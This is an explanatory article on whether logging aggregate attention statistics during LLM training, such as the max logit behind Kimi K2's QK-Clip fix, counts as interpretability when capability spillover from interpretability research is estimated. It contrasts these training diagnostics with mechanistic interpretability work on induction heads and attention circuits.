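# Whether monitoring aggregate activation statistics counts as interpretability when capability spillover is tallied

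## Background: two reasons to look inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output, usually by examining what happens in between. Engineers who train large language models also look inside them, logging summary numbers about the model's internals during training because some of those numbers change before a training run goes wrong. Whether this monitoring counts as interpretability matters mainly to people who want to estimate how far interpretability research has made AI systems more capable.

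### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "interpretability" may become "interpret" and "ability". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. In one line:

text → tokens → vectors → (attention layer → MLP layer), repeated many times → probabilities for the next token

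A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. An aggregate activation statistic is one number that summarises many activations, such as their average size or their maximum.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, which carries each token's vector through the model's layers. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. The stream itself does no processing, so Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel between layers. It can be hundreds of numbers wide in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*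 (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains that MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within one position in the text, and attention layers move it between positions.

An attention layer contains many heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful at this position, and the key describes what information a position can provide. The head multiplies the query at one position with the key at another and rescales the result to get a score, called the attention logit. The softmax function then turns all the logits for one query into positive weights that add up to one. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the logits were ten times larger, the first token would get more than 99.99 per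 cent of the weight. The head averages the values using these weights, and the result goes into the residual stream. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight.

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 61 layers with 64 attention heads each, according to the Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). A text of 4,000 tokens gives each of these 3,904 heads about eight million query-key pairs. That is too many to read one at a time, so anyone who wants to learn from them has to summarize them in a few numbers or study one head closely.

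### Training runs and loss spikes

A training run starts from random weights. At each step, the model receives a batch of text and predicts every next token. The loss is higher when the model gave less probability to the tokens that came next. A rule called the optimizer then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch.

Large training runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks to months, according to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites one of the few public cost figures. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model, at a rental cost of $5.576 million, or two dollars an hour. That figure dates from 2024 and leaves out earlier research and test runs. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, while the larger model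 in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) learned from 33 trillion and has 1.6 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *No Second Run* (2026) reports three months of training for a much smaller model, with 30 billion parameters. It estimates that such a run takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, and says most projects can afford only one at full length.

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss during training. Some spikes recover by themselves. Others end the run, and the worst of these come late. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) call these late spikes "time-bomb spikes" in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. They trained models of 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times what a standard rule of thumb recommends for that size. Two of the runs followed almost the same loss curve until most of the compute had been used.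 Then the run with the higher learning rate (the size of the weight changes at each step) stopped improving and got steadily worse.

The usual remedies for a loss spike are to reload an earlier saved copy of the weights, skip the data around the spike, or change the learning rate, but these fixes often do not last. Chen and colleagues skipped the batches that had set off fast, recoverable spikes and restored the optimizer's earlier state, but this only postponed the next spike. When DeepSeek trained V4 at full scale, spikes also came back after rollbacks. Its engineers traced them to extreme values in the parts of the model that route each token to a few of many sub-networks. As part of the remedy, they used a system that automatically detects a loss spike, rolls training back a short way, and trains for a while with routing decisions from slightly older weights. The team says it does not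 have a full theoretical account of why this works.

Training teams log internal numbers as well as the loss mainly because a jump in the loss comes too late for early detection. Huang and colleagues deliberately degraded the arithmetic in the attention layers of a model with 8 billion parameters. By step 15,000, a statistic of the model's recent weight changes already differed from that of a healthy run, but the loss kept falling until near step 19,000. The fault was artificial, and the statistic summarised weight changes rather than activations, but large training projects log activation statistics in the hope of similar early warning. These include attention entropy, which measures how spread out a head's attention weights are, and the max logit, the largest attention logit of a head over a batch. A stability diagnostic is an aggregate statistic that a team logs during training to detect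 or explain a run that is going wrong.

### Watching a curve and explaining a head

*QK-Clip* (Su Jianlin, 2025) gives an insider's account of how the Kimi Team dealt with a rising max logit. The team wanted to train K2 with Muon, an optimizer that gets more out of each token than the standard choice. In a test run with a 53-billion-parameter model, the team soon saw the max logit pass 1,000, a level at which it expected loss spikes and occasional outright failure. In an earlier 16-billion-parameter model, the max logit had peaked at about 120 and come down without help, so this was a problem of scale. After several indirect remedies failed, the team had the training code scale down the weights that produce a head's queries and keys whenever that head's max logit went above 100.

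K2's run took about 220,000 steps. Heads began to cross the threshold at around step 7,000, and none did after about step 70,000. The loss curve shows no spike over 15.5 trillion tokens. Few teams would pay for a full-size run without the fix, and the Kimi Team compared K2 with a smaller one, so it is hard to say exactly how much the fix contributed to the smooth loss curve.

*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) had already given some evidence that the max logit predicts instability. In its experiments, every run whose max logit exceeded 10,000 diverged. The researchers also fitted a curve to the max logits of models of different sizes and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would be unstable at a particular learning rate. When they trained that model, it diverged. Neither they nor the Kimi Team needed to know what any of the heads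 did.

A researcher who studies a single attention head wants to know what it does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining attention heads and applies it to Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. One head in the middle layers attended mostly between place names, with some people and sports teams mixed in. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team people most associate with him, which did not fit the obvious guess that the head links teams to their players.

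The researchers wrote 185 test sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. The head's internal vectors matched this pattern. A country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47, where −1 means opposite directions) and was nearly unrelated to the keys of cities elsewhere (+0.01). At least in these sentences, the head suppresses attention between things that belong together.

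The head's behavior was messier in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the residual stream at that word. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. They think they have explained only part of what the later head does. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for something identifiable, here Zambia. A circuit is a set of connected components, such as these two heads, that together carry out an identifiable computation.

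This kind of work is called mechanistic interpretability. Elhage and colleagues compare it to reverse engineering, in which a programmer tries to recover readable source code from a compiled program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says it aims to understand the computational mechanisms that underlie a network's capabilities. Both practices start from the same attention logits, but the engineer keeps only the largest one and would apply the same fix whatever the head did, while the researcher uses them to explain what the head does. That explanation does not show whether the training run was ever in danger.

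### Capability spillover

Capability spillover is a gain in AI capability caused by research done for another purpose. Writers on AI safety also call it a capabilities externality. They worry about it in interpretability because many people do this research to make AI safer, but a better understanding of networks may also help others build stronger ones.

The fullest discussion is *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a post from around the start of 2023. It argues that publishing is good as long as the work does not advance capabilities more than alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), which is often hard to predict. Nobody can take an idea back once it is online, and most machine-learning readers care more about performance than safety. The post describes three routes for spillover. An interpretability result might directly improve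 a model or give capability researchers an idea, and interpretability tools might speed up those researchers' work by showing sooner whether a change to a model worked.

Few cases of capability spillover were known at that time. The post reports no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable, and two capability papers that named interpretability work as a core motivation. One known example of such inspiration is H3, a December 2022 design for handling longer texts. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents it as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. With so few cases, including or omitting a single large one changes the estimate a great deal.

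Participants in the discussion disagreed about how much to worry. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought the field had so far done little for capabilities or safety, mostly because it was not yet very good, and expected it to advance both if it succeeded. Stephen Casper, another researcher quoted in the post, asked whether mechanistic interpretability was the right category to ask about, since basic insights into machine learning carry similar risks wherever they come from.

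The worry still has practical consequences. The post recommends that researchers first show work with high capability potential to a small circle of trusted people. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* advises them to move to less risky sub-topics and to be careful about what they share with whom. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argued that Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, should consider which work to hold back because it had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. This advice is for people who do or publish the research. Extending it to funders is a small inference, since a funder who pays for safety and also gets faster capability progress will want to know how much of each the money bought.

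### The question

Spillover accounting is an attempt to estimate the capability and safety gains that a category of research is responsible for. It needs a boundary rule, which decides what work belongs to the category.

The Kimi K2 team logged an internal statistic from a model, saw it climb, built a fix based on it, and then trained a trillion-parameter model. The rule matters here because it determines whether making larger models trainable in this way counts as capability spillover from interpretability.

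One could argue that monitoring aggregate activation statistics should not count as interpretability, because including the resulting capability gains makes the spillover from mechanistic research look larger than it is. One could also argue that it should count, because engineers and interpretability researchers share tools for looking inside networks, and an honest tally should reflect that. Hardly anyone has argued either position in print for this exact case. Both arguments are reconstructed from more general views about what interpretability is and who deserves credit or blame for a technical advance.

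## What the statistics measure and how a training fix uses them

The short formulas for activation norms, attention entropy and the max logit show what information an engineer loses by summarizing a model's activations as a curve.

### Three formulas

The root-mean-square (RMS) norm measures the typical size of the entries in an activation vector. For a vector x with d entries,

RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d)

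The RMS norm is the square root of the average squared entry of a vector. To get a single curve per layer, a team averages again over the tokens in a batch. The result omits the signs of the entries, the direction of the vector, and how evenly its size is spread across the entries. For example, the vectors (3, −3, 3, −3) and (6, 0, 0, 0) both have an RMS norm of 3.

That loss of detail can matter in practice. Many large models contain layers that divide each vector by its RMS norm, which brings the norm to 1. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models unrelated to Kimi K2, points out that a single entry can still be as large as √d for a vector with d entries, or about 90 when d is 8,192. The team normalised smaller groups of entries separately, which lowers the maximum size of an entry, and reports that training became much more stable.

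A norm that keeps rising or falling is a sign that the scale of the computation is drifting. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe one such failure in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*. In larger models and at higher learning rates, the vectors entering the last normalising layer can grow. That layer then shrinks the gradients, which tell the optimizer how to change each weight. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model, the gradients in some layers fell to around 10⁻⁸, the size of a small constant that the AdamW optimizer adds to avoid dividing by zero, so the weight changes became too small. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss. The researchers found the problem by plotting the RMS of the gradients against model size.

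Attention entropy starts from a single query. If the head gives weights p₁ to p_n to the n tokens it can attend to, then

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_n log p_n)

H is zero when one token has all the weight and log n when all n tokens have equal weight. The logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier softmax example give an entropy of 0.83, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. Multiplying those logits by ten reduces the entropy to 0.0005. Averaging H over all the queries in a batch gives one number per head.

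Average attention entropy does not show which tokens got the weight. A head that always picks out the right word and a head stuck on a useless one both score near zero. Engineers look for a failure in which entropy falls to near zero and stays there. At that point the softmax barely responds to small changes in the logits, so training can do little to correct the head.

Huang and colleagues use the same formula to monitor routers, the parts of a model that choose sub-networks for each token. Across the published models they checked, average router entropy ranged from about 49 to 94 per cent of its maximum. These are finished models that people use, so it would be hard to name a single healthy level of entropy.

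The formula for a head's max logit is:

S = the maximum, over all texts in the batch and all pairs of positions i and j, of (q_i · k_j) / √d

Here q_i is the query at position i, k_j is the key at position j, and d is the number of entries in each. A maximum discards even more information than an average because its value comes from one pair out of many millions. The log doesn't record the two tokens in that pair or the text they came from.

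A max logit that keeps rising means the head's queries and keys are growing without limit. It often comes with low entropy, but it does not have to, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. If all the logits for a query were 400, the weights would be equal and the entropy would be at its maximum.

### How attention logits became something to watch

In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues ran into trouble while training a vision transformer, which processes images, with 22 billion parameters. As Wortsman and colleagues recount, the attention logits grew until the softmax gave nearly all the weight to a single position. Dehghani and colleagues fixed this by normalising each query and key before multiplying them. Engineers call this QK normalisation. After it, a query and a key with d entries each have a length of about √d, so their logit cannot exceed roughly √d, or about 11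 for 128 entries. (Most versions then let the model learn a scale factor, which can raise the ceiling.)

Zhai and colleagues, also in 2023, called the end state "attention entropy collapse". They could make ordinary models unstable by doubling the learning rate. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (Anson and Aitchison, 2025) summarises the Zhai group's remedy as writing each weight matrix as a single learned number times a matrix that cannot lengthen any vector. Any growth in the weights then has to come from that number. Zhai's group, which tracked entropy, seems to have observed the same failure as the group that tracked logits.

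Wortsman and colleagues showed that small models fail in the same way as large ones when trained at high learning rates, so researchers can study these failures without training a model with 22 billion parameters, which few can afford. Without QK normalisation, larger models diverged at lower learning rates than smaller ones. With it, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a very high learning rate of 0.3.

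The logits grew because the queries and keys became longer, not because they became more aligned. The logits still grew when the researchers replaced the softmax with a function that treats each logit separately, which suggests that the growth causes the collapse in entropy rather than the reverse.

Their most direct evidence comes from a network with only 10 million parameters, in which they fixed the max logit at chosen values. The loss began to worsen when the max logit was around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention or MLP layers. In the other experiments, a high learning rate or a large model could have caused both the large logits and the failure. Here the researchers changed only the size of the logits, so this is better evidence that very large logits do harm by themselves.

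### QK-Clip, step by step

The Kimi Team could not use ordinary QK normalisation for K2 because that method needs the full keys. K2 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores a compressed version of the keys to save memory and never rebuilds the full keys while generating text.

Another known remedy, the soft cap, replaces each logit x with τ·tanh(x/τ), which can never exceed τ. Su (2025) says in *Advancing Muon Further on its Scale-up Journey*, an English version of his account of the fix, that he tried this and found that the logits could still grow before the cap was applied. After several other attempts, he realised that the max logit was the most direct signal for when to shrink the weights, and by how much.

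The method has five steps:

1. While the model computes its predictions, the training code records each head's max logit, S.
2. The optimizer updates all the weights as usual.
3. The code compares S with a threshold, τ, which the team set to 100 for K2.
4. It computes γ = min(1, τ/S). A head at or below the threshold gets γ = 1 and does not change.
5. It multiplies the head's query weights and its key weights by √γ each.

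A logit is the product of a query and a key, so scaling both by √γ multiplies the logit by γ. If a head has a max logit of 400, γ is 100/400 = 0.25 and √γ is 0.5. The code halves both matrices, and the logit falls to 400 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100. In a real run the result is approximately 100, because the optimizer has changed the weights since the code measured S.

QK-Clip also divides every other logit in that head by four, which makes the head's attention flatter. If one token's logit were 8 higher than another's, that token would get about 3,000 times as much weight before the clip. After the clip, the difference would be 2, and the token would get only about seven times as much.

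The fix could plausibly damage a model, so the team tested it by training two models with 3 billion parameters, one of them with an aggressive threshold of 30. According to *Kimi K2*, the loss curves were almost the same, and there was no statistically significant drop in performance on later tasks. This is reassuring, but it is one comparison at less than a hundredth of K2's size.

The last step is slightly more complicated for K2 because each logit in MLA is the sum of two products. One uses a query and a key that belong to the head. The other encodes position and uses a key that all the heads share. Shrinking the shared key would affect every head, so the code leaves it unchanged and multiplies the head's position query by the full γ. Both products, and therefore the logit, are still multiplied by γ.

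The first version of QK-Clip recorded one max logit per layer and clipped all the heads in the layer together. When the team looked at the heads separately, it found that only a few in each layer had exploding logits. Clipping shrank the others unnecessarily, and the effect compounds, since multiplying by 0.99 five hundred times leaves less than one per cent of the original value. Su calls this over-clipping. The team fixed it by recording the max logit for each head, a slightly less aggregated statistic.

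In K2's spike-free run, 12.7 per cent of the heads, or roughly 500 of 3,904, crossed the threshold at least once, and the code never modified the others.

The team also has a hypothesis about why Muon makes logits explode. The inputs to an attention layer are normalised, so very large logits must come from the query and key matrices. Muon's updates push on a matrix equally in all directions, while updates from Adam, the more common optimizer, push mostly in a few. An even push may be more likely to line up with a direction the matrix already stretches strongly and increase that stretch. Since each logit depends on both matrices, growth in one multiplies growth in the other.

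The hypothesis has some support, because the team found that weights trained with Muon stretch vectors more evenly across directions, as it assumes. But Su also observed exploding logits in DeepSeek-V3, a model trained with Adam, so Muon cannot be the only cause. The hypothesis explains how an optimizer changes matrices, and that explanation would be the same whether the head tracked place names or punctuation.

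### Watching, fixing and false alarms

Developers can log the max logit without acting on it. NVIDIA's *core.optimizer.qk_clip* documents a function that clips the weights by default but has an option to record the max logit and leave the weights unchanged. The function returns the same number either way, but with the option on it is purely a stability diagnostic. This distinction matters for capability spillover because logging the max logit does not improve a model unless a person or program acts on the result.

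*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) provides experimental evidence that the choice of intervention affects whether training recovers. The experiments used training runs in which low-precision arithmetic made attention collapse, and varied only the response while keeping the alarm and the moment of intervention fixed. Clipping the queries and keys rescued both runs, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. An adjustment inside the softmax calculation rescued neither, with final losses of 6.45 and 8.07. The alarm alone therefore can't explain why two of the four runs recovered.

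A model that works normally can also set off an alarm. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured the logits of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model. Its max logit was about 4,800, and between 26 and 28 heads exceeded K2's threshold of 100. The paper identifies these as attention-sink heads, which put much of their weight on a token that carries little information. The max logit stayed within one per cent of its starting value during further training. QK-Clip was unnecessary for this model, and it was harmful when combined with the paper's training method.

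The published values do not line up into a simple scale of danger:

| Max logit | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 120 | Kimi Team's 16-billion-parameter model | Came down without help |
| Above 1,000 | Kimi Team's 53-billion-parameter model | The team expected loss spikes and developed QK-Clip |
| About 1,000 | 10-million-parameter test network | Loss began to get worse |
| About 4,800 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Worked normally |
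| Above 10,000 | Wortsman and colleagues' training runs | All diverged |

An engineer who sees a max logit of 2,000 also needs to know whether it is still rising, which heads produce it, and how the developer trained the model. The max logit is useful mainly as a trend within one run.

### Other ways to control the logits

QK-Clip solved a problem with one kind of attention, and not all other teams have adopted it. DeepSeek designed V4's attention layers so that it could normalise the queries and compressed keys directly. Its report, *DeepSeek-V4*, says that this prevents exploding logits and that the team therefore does not use QK-Clip. According to Su, Google made a similar change earlier, replacing the soft cap it used in Gemma 2 with QK normalisation in Gemma 3.

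Anson and Aitchison argue for controlling how quickly the logits change rather than how large they are. If a head's keys are large, even a small change in its queries will move the logits a lot, and vice versa. Their method therefore lowers the learning rate of the query weights as the key weights grow, and does the same for the key weights as the query weights grow, without needing to measure the logits.

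They tested this on models with about a billion parameters. At the highest learning rate, their method prevented instability but QK-Clip did not. With MLA, their method also gave the best results of those that remain practical when the model generates text. The runs lasted only 5,000 steps, fewer than K2's first heads took to cross the threshold, so it is unclear how well the result carries over to a full-size run.

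*Musec* (2026) also found limits to QK-Clip. At the highest learning rate tested, Muon with QK-Clip failed to converge on two of three small models and reached a much worse loss on the third. The two studies show that capping the max logit does not guarantee a stable run. They do not show that QK-Clip was the wrong choice for K2, since both failures happened at the top of the range of learning rates tested.

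DeepSeek's experience with V4 supports the same conclusion at full scale. V4 had loss spikes even though its attention logits were under control, because the extreme values were in the routed sub-networks, where a max-logit monitor would have missed them. The team changed the routing, limited one set of activations in those sub-networks to between −10 and 10, and capped another at 10.

### The cost of logging

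A model that uses RMS normalisation already computes the RMS norm of each vector it normalises, so logging the norm takes almost no extra compute. The max logit is harder to get because modern training code does not store the attention logits.

Storing all of K2's attention logits for a single 4,000-token text, at two bytes each, would take more than 60 gigabytes. The standard solution is FlashAttention, a fused kernel (a GPU program that combines several steps into one). It computes the logits in small blocks in the chip's fast memory, uses each block immediately and then discards it. This saves a lot of memory and time but leaves no table of logits to take a maximum over.

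A team can get the max logit by modifying the kernel or by computing the logits a second time. Huang and colleagues consider both unacceptable in a large training run. They prefer to monitor weight changes, which are available without modifying the kernel.

SandAI's *Support Muon QK-Clip* describes a kernel that keeps a running maximum of the attention scores for each head as it processes the blocks, then combines the results from different GPUs. This slowed the attention computation by about 1 to 2.5 per cent in ordinary cases, and by 2 to 3.5 per cent when a batch contained texts of different lengths. The slowdown for a whole training run would be smaller, since attention is only part of the work. Even 3.5 per cent of the rental cost of DeepSeek's V3 run would be less than $200,000, which is a small expense if it prevents one serious failure.

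The larger obstacle is probably engineering time. Somebody has to write and maintain the custom kernel, and SandAI leaves the feature off by default. Anson and Aitchison mention that QK-Clip has the drawback of needing custom attention code. Their own measurements were less demanding, since they only recorded logit statistics periodically on a small, separate set of texts. This would be enough to see a slow upward trend, but QK-Clip needs a value for every head at every step.

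Attention entropy has the same problem, because the kernel also discards the attention weights. A query's entropy equals the log of the softmax denominator minus the attention-weighted average of the logits. Fused kernels commonly return the first term, so a modified kernel would need to keep one more running sum to compute the second.

Fused kernels can also cause the instability that engineers are trying to detect. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that rounding errors in the kernel's backward pass, which computes the gradients, can build up and destabilise training much later. By 2026 some researchers had begun to design monitors for such errors.

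### What training teams logged in 2026

According to Huang and colleagues, training teams commonly monitor the size of gradients and weights, and developers of the largest models also use attention entropy, the max logit and the similarity of router weights. Most of the work they cite for this dates from 2023 to 2025. Reports on 2026 models are more mixed.

*K2-Horizon* is unusually open about how its team handled instability. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters and trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, about as many as Kimi K2. The automatic monitor tracked only the loss. Every 30 minutes, it checked for ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97, including at least one above 1.2, and if it found them, it restarted the run from a recent checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

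The run was much less stable than Kimi K2's. The team counted 376 spike episodes, including those on stretches of training that it later discarded. It rolled back past the latest checkpoint 40 times, losing 4,217 steps in the worst case. Once, the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before rolling back to an earlier one got it past the problem. The team had deliberately set no limit on these restarts so that an engineer would notice and decide how far to roll back.

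It is unclear whether monitoring activations would have prevented this, because the two models differ in their data, optimizer and design, and the team does not know what caused most of the spikes. The team checked the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradients, for warning signs and found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. It thinks the rise in those steps may already be part of the spike.

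DeepSeek also used the loss, not activations, as its trigger for V4. Looking at activations helped its engineers diagnose the spikes and choose a remedy.

Some logged quantities are also used in the training objective. The z-loss, for example, addresses a second instability that Wortsman and colleagues reproduced, in which the scores for the model's final predictions drift to very negative values. It adds a small penalty, 0.0001 × (log Z)² in their experiments, where Z is the denominator of the final softmax. Chen and colleagues describe it as a common part of current training recipes. A team that uses it no longer has to watch for the drift, because training pushes against it.

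Companies probably log much more than they publish, so a statistic missing from a report may still have been logged. Of the large runs with publicly described safeguards, though, only Kimi K2's had code that changed the weights in response to an activation statistic at each step. K2-Horizon and V4 responded to the loss. Logging activation statistics may therefore be much more common than the capability gains that depend on it.

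## What reverse engineering recovers that a summary number does not

To reverse-engineer a behavior, a researcher splits the computation behind it into parts, works out what each part does, and then changes a part to see whether the behavior changes as predicted. The last step matters because a description can fit every example the researcher has looked at and still be wrong.

### The induction head

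Given the text "ABABA", a model with an induction head will predict B, because B followed A earlier. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. The prediction takes two heads working in sequence:

1. At every position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and writes information about it into the residual stream. Each B now carries the information that an A came before it.
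2. The induction head, in the second layer, computes a query from the final A. Its keys describe the token *before* each position, so the query matches the positions that come just after an A. Those are the two Bs.
3. The induction head copies what it finds there, which raises the probability of B.

Elhage and colleagues call the part of a head that determines where it attends the QK circuit (for query and key), and the part that determines how this affects the prediction the OV circuit (for output and value). They checked their account on sequences of random tokens, repeated three times. The induction heads still found the right token, which they could only have done by using the repetition, because normal word patterns are no help in random text.

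Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) turned this test into a definition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head is any head that, on repeated random text, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes the model more likely to predict it. When they removed these heads from small models without MLP layers, the models lost almost all in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They did not remove induction heads from their largest models, where their evidence was mostly correlational.

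*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same kind of test on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which had to learn artificial token sequences from context. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance. The largest did much worse than before but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random made little difference, so the damage did not come just from having fewer heads. This is good causal evidence, but it covers one artificial task and models that are small by 2026 standards.

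Olsson and colleagues also followed 34 models through training. The induction heads formed abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before they formed, loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, and afterwards it was about 0.4 nats lower. (A nat is the unit of loss and entropy with natural logarithms.) Both changes appear as a small bump on the overall loss curve.

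The bump in the loss curve averages over predictions that improved and predictions that got worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An engineer with only the loss curve could tell that something had changed at that point in training, but not that the model had begun to copy from earlier text.

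### Taking larger models apart

Single neurons are often a poor place to start in a larger model because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe this as a major challenge for the field. Researchers often deal with it by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of directions:

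x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction that may turn out to be a feature, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce x accurately while keeping nearly all the f values at zero. A researcher then reads the texts in which a direction is strongly present and labels the direction, for example "name of an aunt or uncle". The sum only approximates x, and the labels are human judgements.

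In an attribution graph, the nodes are the features active on one prompt, and each edge shows how much one feature contributes to another or to the output. Early versions treated attention patterns as fixed, so they could show that information had moved from one token to a later one, but not why a head had attended to the earlier token.

Kamath and colleagues filled part of this gap in 2025. An attention logit is the product of a query and a key. Both are sums of features, so the logit is a sum with one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature (plus terms for the constants and errors). Sorting these terms by size shows which feature pairs contribute most to attention.

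In one example of induction, Claude Haiku 3.5 reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and predicts "Sally". The older graph showed only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally". The new method showed that the relevant attention heads attended to that word partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, the researchers chose between about 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads and suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in the keys that those heads computed for "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The researchers think they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they held the attention of all the other heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

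The method doesn't automatically show why a head ignored the other tokens. In a multiple-choice example, the researchers could not trace the circuit all the way back because the autoencoders' errors obscured it.

Activation patching is a more general way to test such an account. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's output changes to match the first's. If it does, that activation probably carries the relevant information.

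*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) applies a method closely related to patching to Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. Each of the 3,000 prompts described nine objects in nine boxes, followed by a question such as which box the jam was in. An attention head could find the answer by order (jam came second, so its box is the second) or by the word "jam" itself. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing.

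For each head, the researchers compared how the query interacted with the key of the right box and with the keys of wrong boxes. Subtracting one from the other removed whatever the two cases had in common. Information about order usually occupied two or three directions, and information about the word nine or ten. They could then write each logit as

logit = part due to order + part due to the word + unexplained remainder

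Next they took 1,000 new prompts and swapped these directions between the key of the right box and the key of another. Swapping either set moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The method can leave a substantial part unexplained, and it only finds features a researcher has already thought to look for.

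### Equal numbers, different computations

Lee and colleagues point out that a logit is a single number, so it doesn't show how two tokens interact. A logit of 8 could be 6 from the word, 1 from order and 1 unexplained, or 1 from the word, 6 from order and 1 unexplained. A monitor would show the same value for heads with either breakdown, but the heads would choose different boxes if someone shuffled the list.

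Two heads can also have the same statistics while they attend to different tokens. Suppose a model has read the four tokens "Sally thanked Tom because", and two heads have these logits at the last one:

| | Sally | thanked | Tom | because | Max logit | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.009 nats |
| Second head | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.009 nats |

The two heads each put 99.9 per cent of their attention on one token. The first retrieves information about Sally and the second about Tom, and this difference could determine whether the model continues with "she" or "he".

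Logging more statistics of the same kind would not help, because shuffling the logits among the tokens leaves their maximum, mean, variance and entropy unchanged. An engineer would have to record where the largest logit was, and even that would not explain why the head attended there.

Kamath and colleagues found something similar in a real model. They asked Claude Haiku 3.5 whether a banana is yellow and, separately, whether it is red. One group of heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they did not match. Both questions therefore produced strong attention between the same two positions, but in different heads. A team that pooled statistics over all heads could easily see similar values for the true statement and the false one.

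The researchers confirmed the account by changing these heads' inputs. In the "yellow" question, they suppressed a "yellow" feature in the queries and added a "red" one. The first group of heads attended less to "banana", the second group attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

Knowing which token a head attends to is still not enough to know what the head does. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines one head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier appearance and makes the word less likely. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers raise the probability of "love" and the head lowers it, which leaves more probability for "war".

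In the aunt example, an induction head and a copy-suppression head could therefore have identical attention logits, put nearly all their attention on "Sally", and have opposite effects on the prediction. No statistic of those logits could distinguish the two heads, because they differ in their OV circuits.

McDougall and colleagues also measured how complete their explanation was by deleting everything the head did except the mechanism they had described. This preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text. Max logits and entropies have no comparable score, because they do not explain what a head does.

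### One reading, different meanings

The same statistic can also be a warning in one model and normal in another. A max logit above 1,000 worried the Kimi Team, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct works normally at about 4,800. In *Muon-RT*, Das, Verma and Mishra (2026) measured every head of that model on 24 prompts, then trained it further with three different optimizers.

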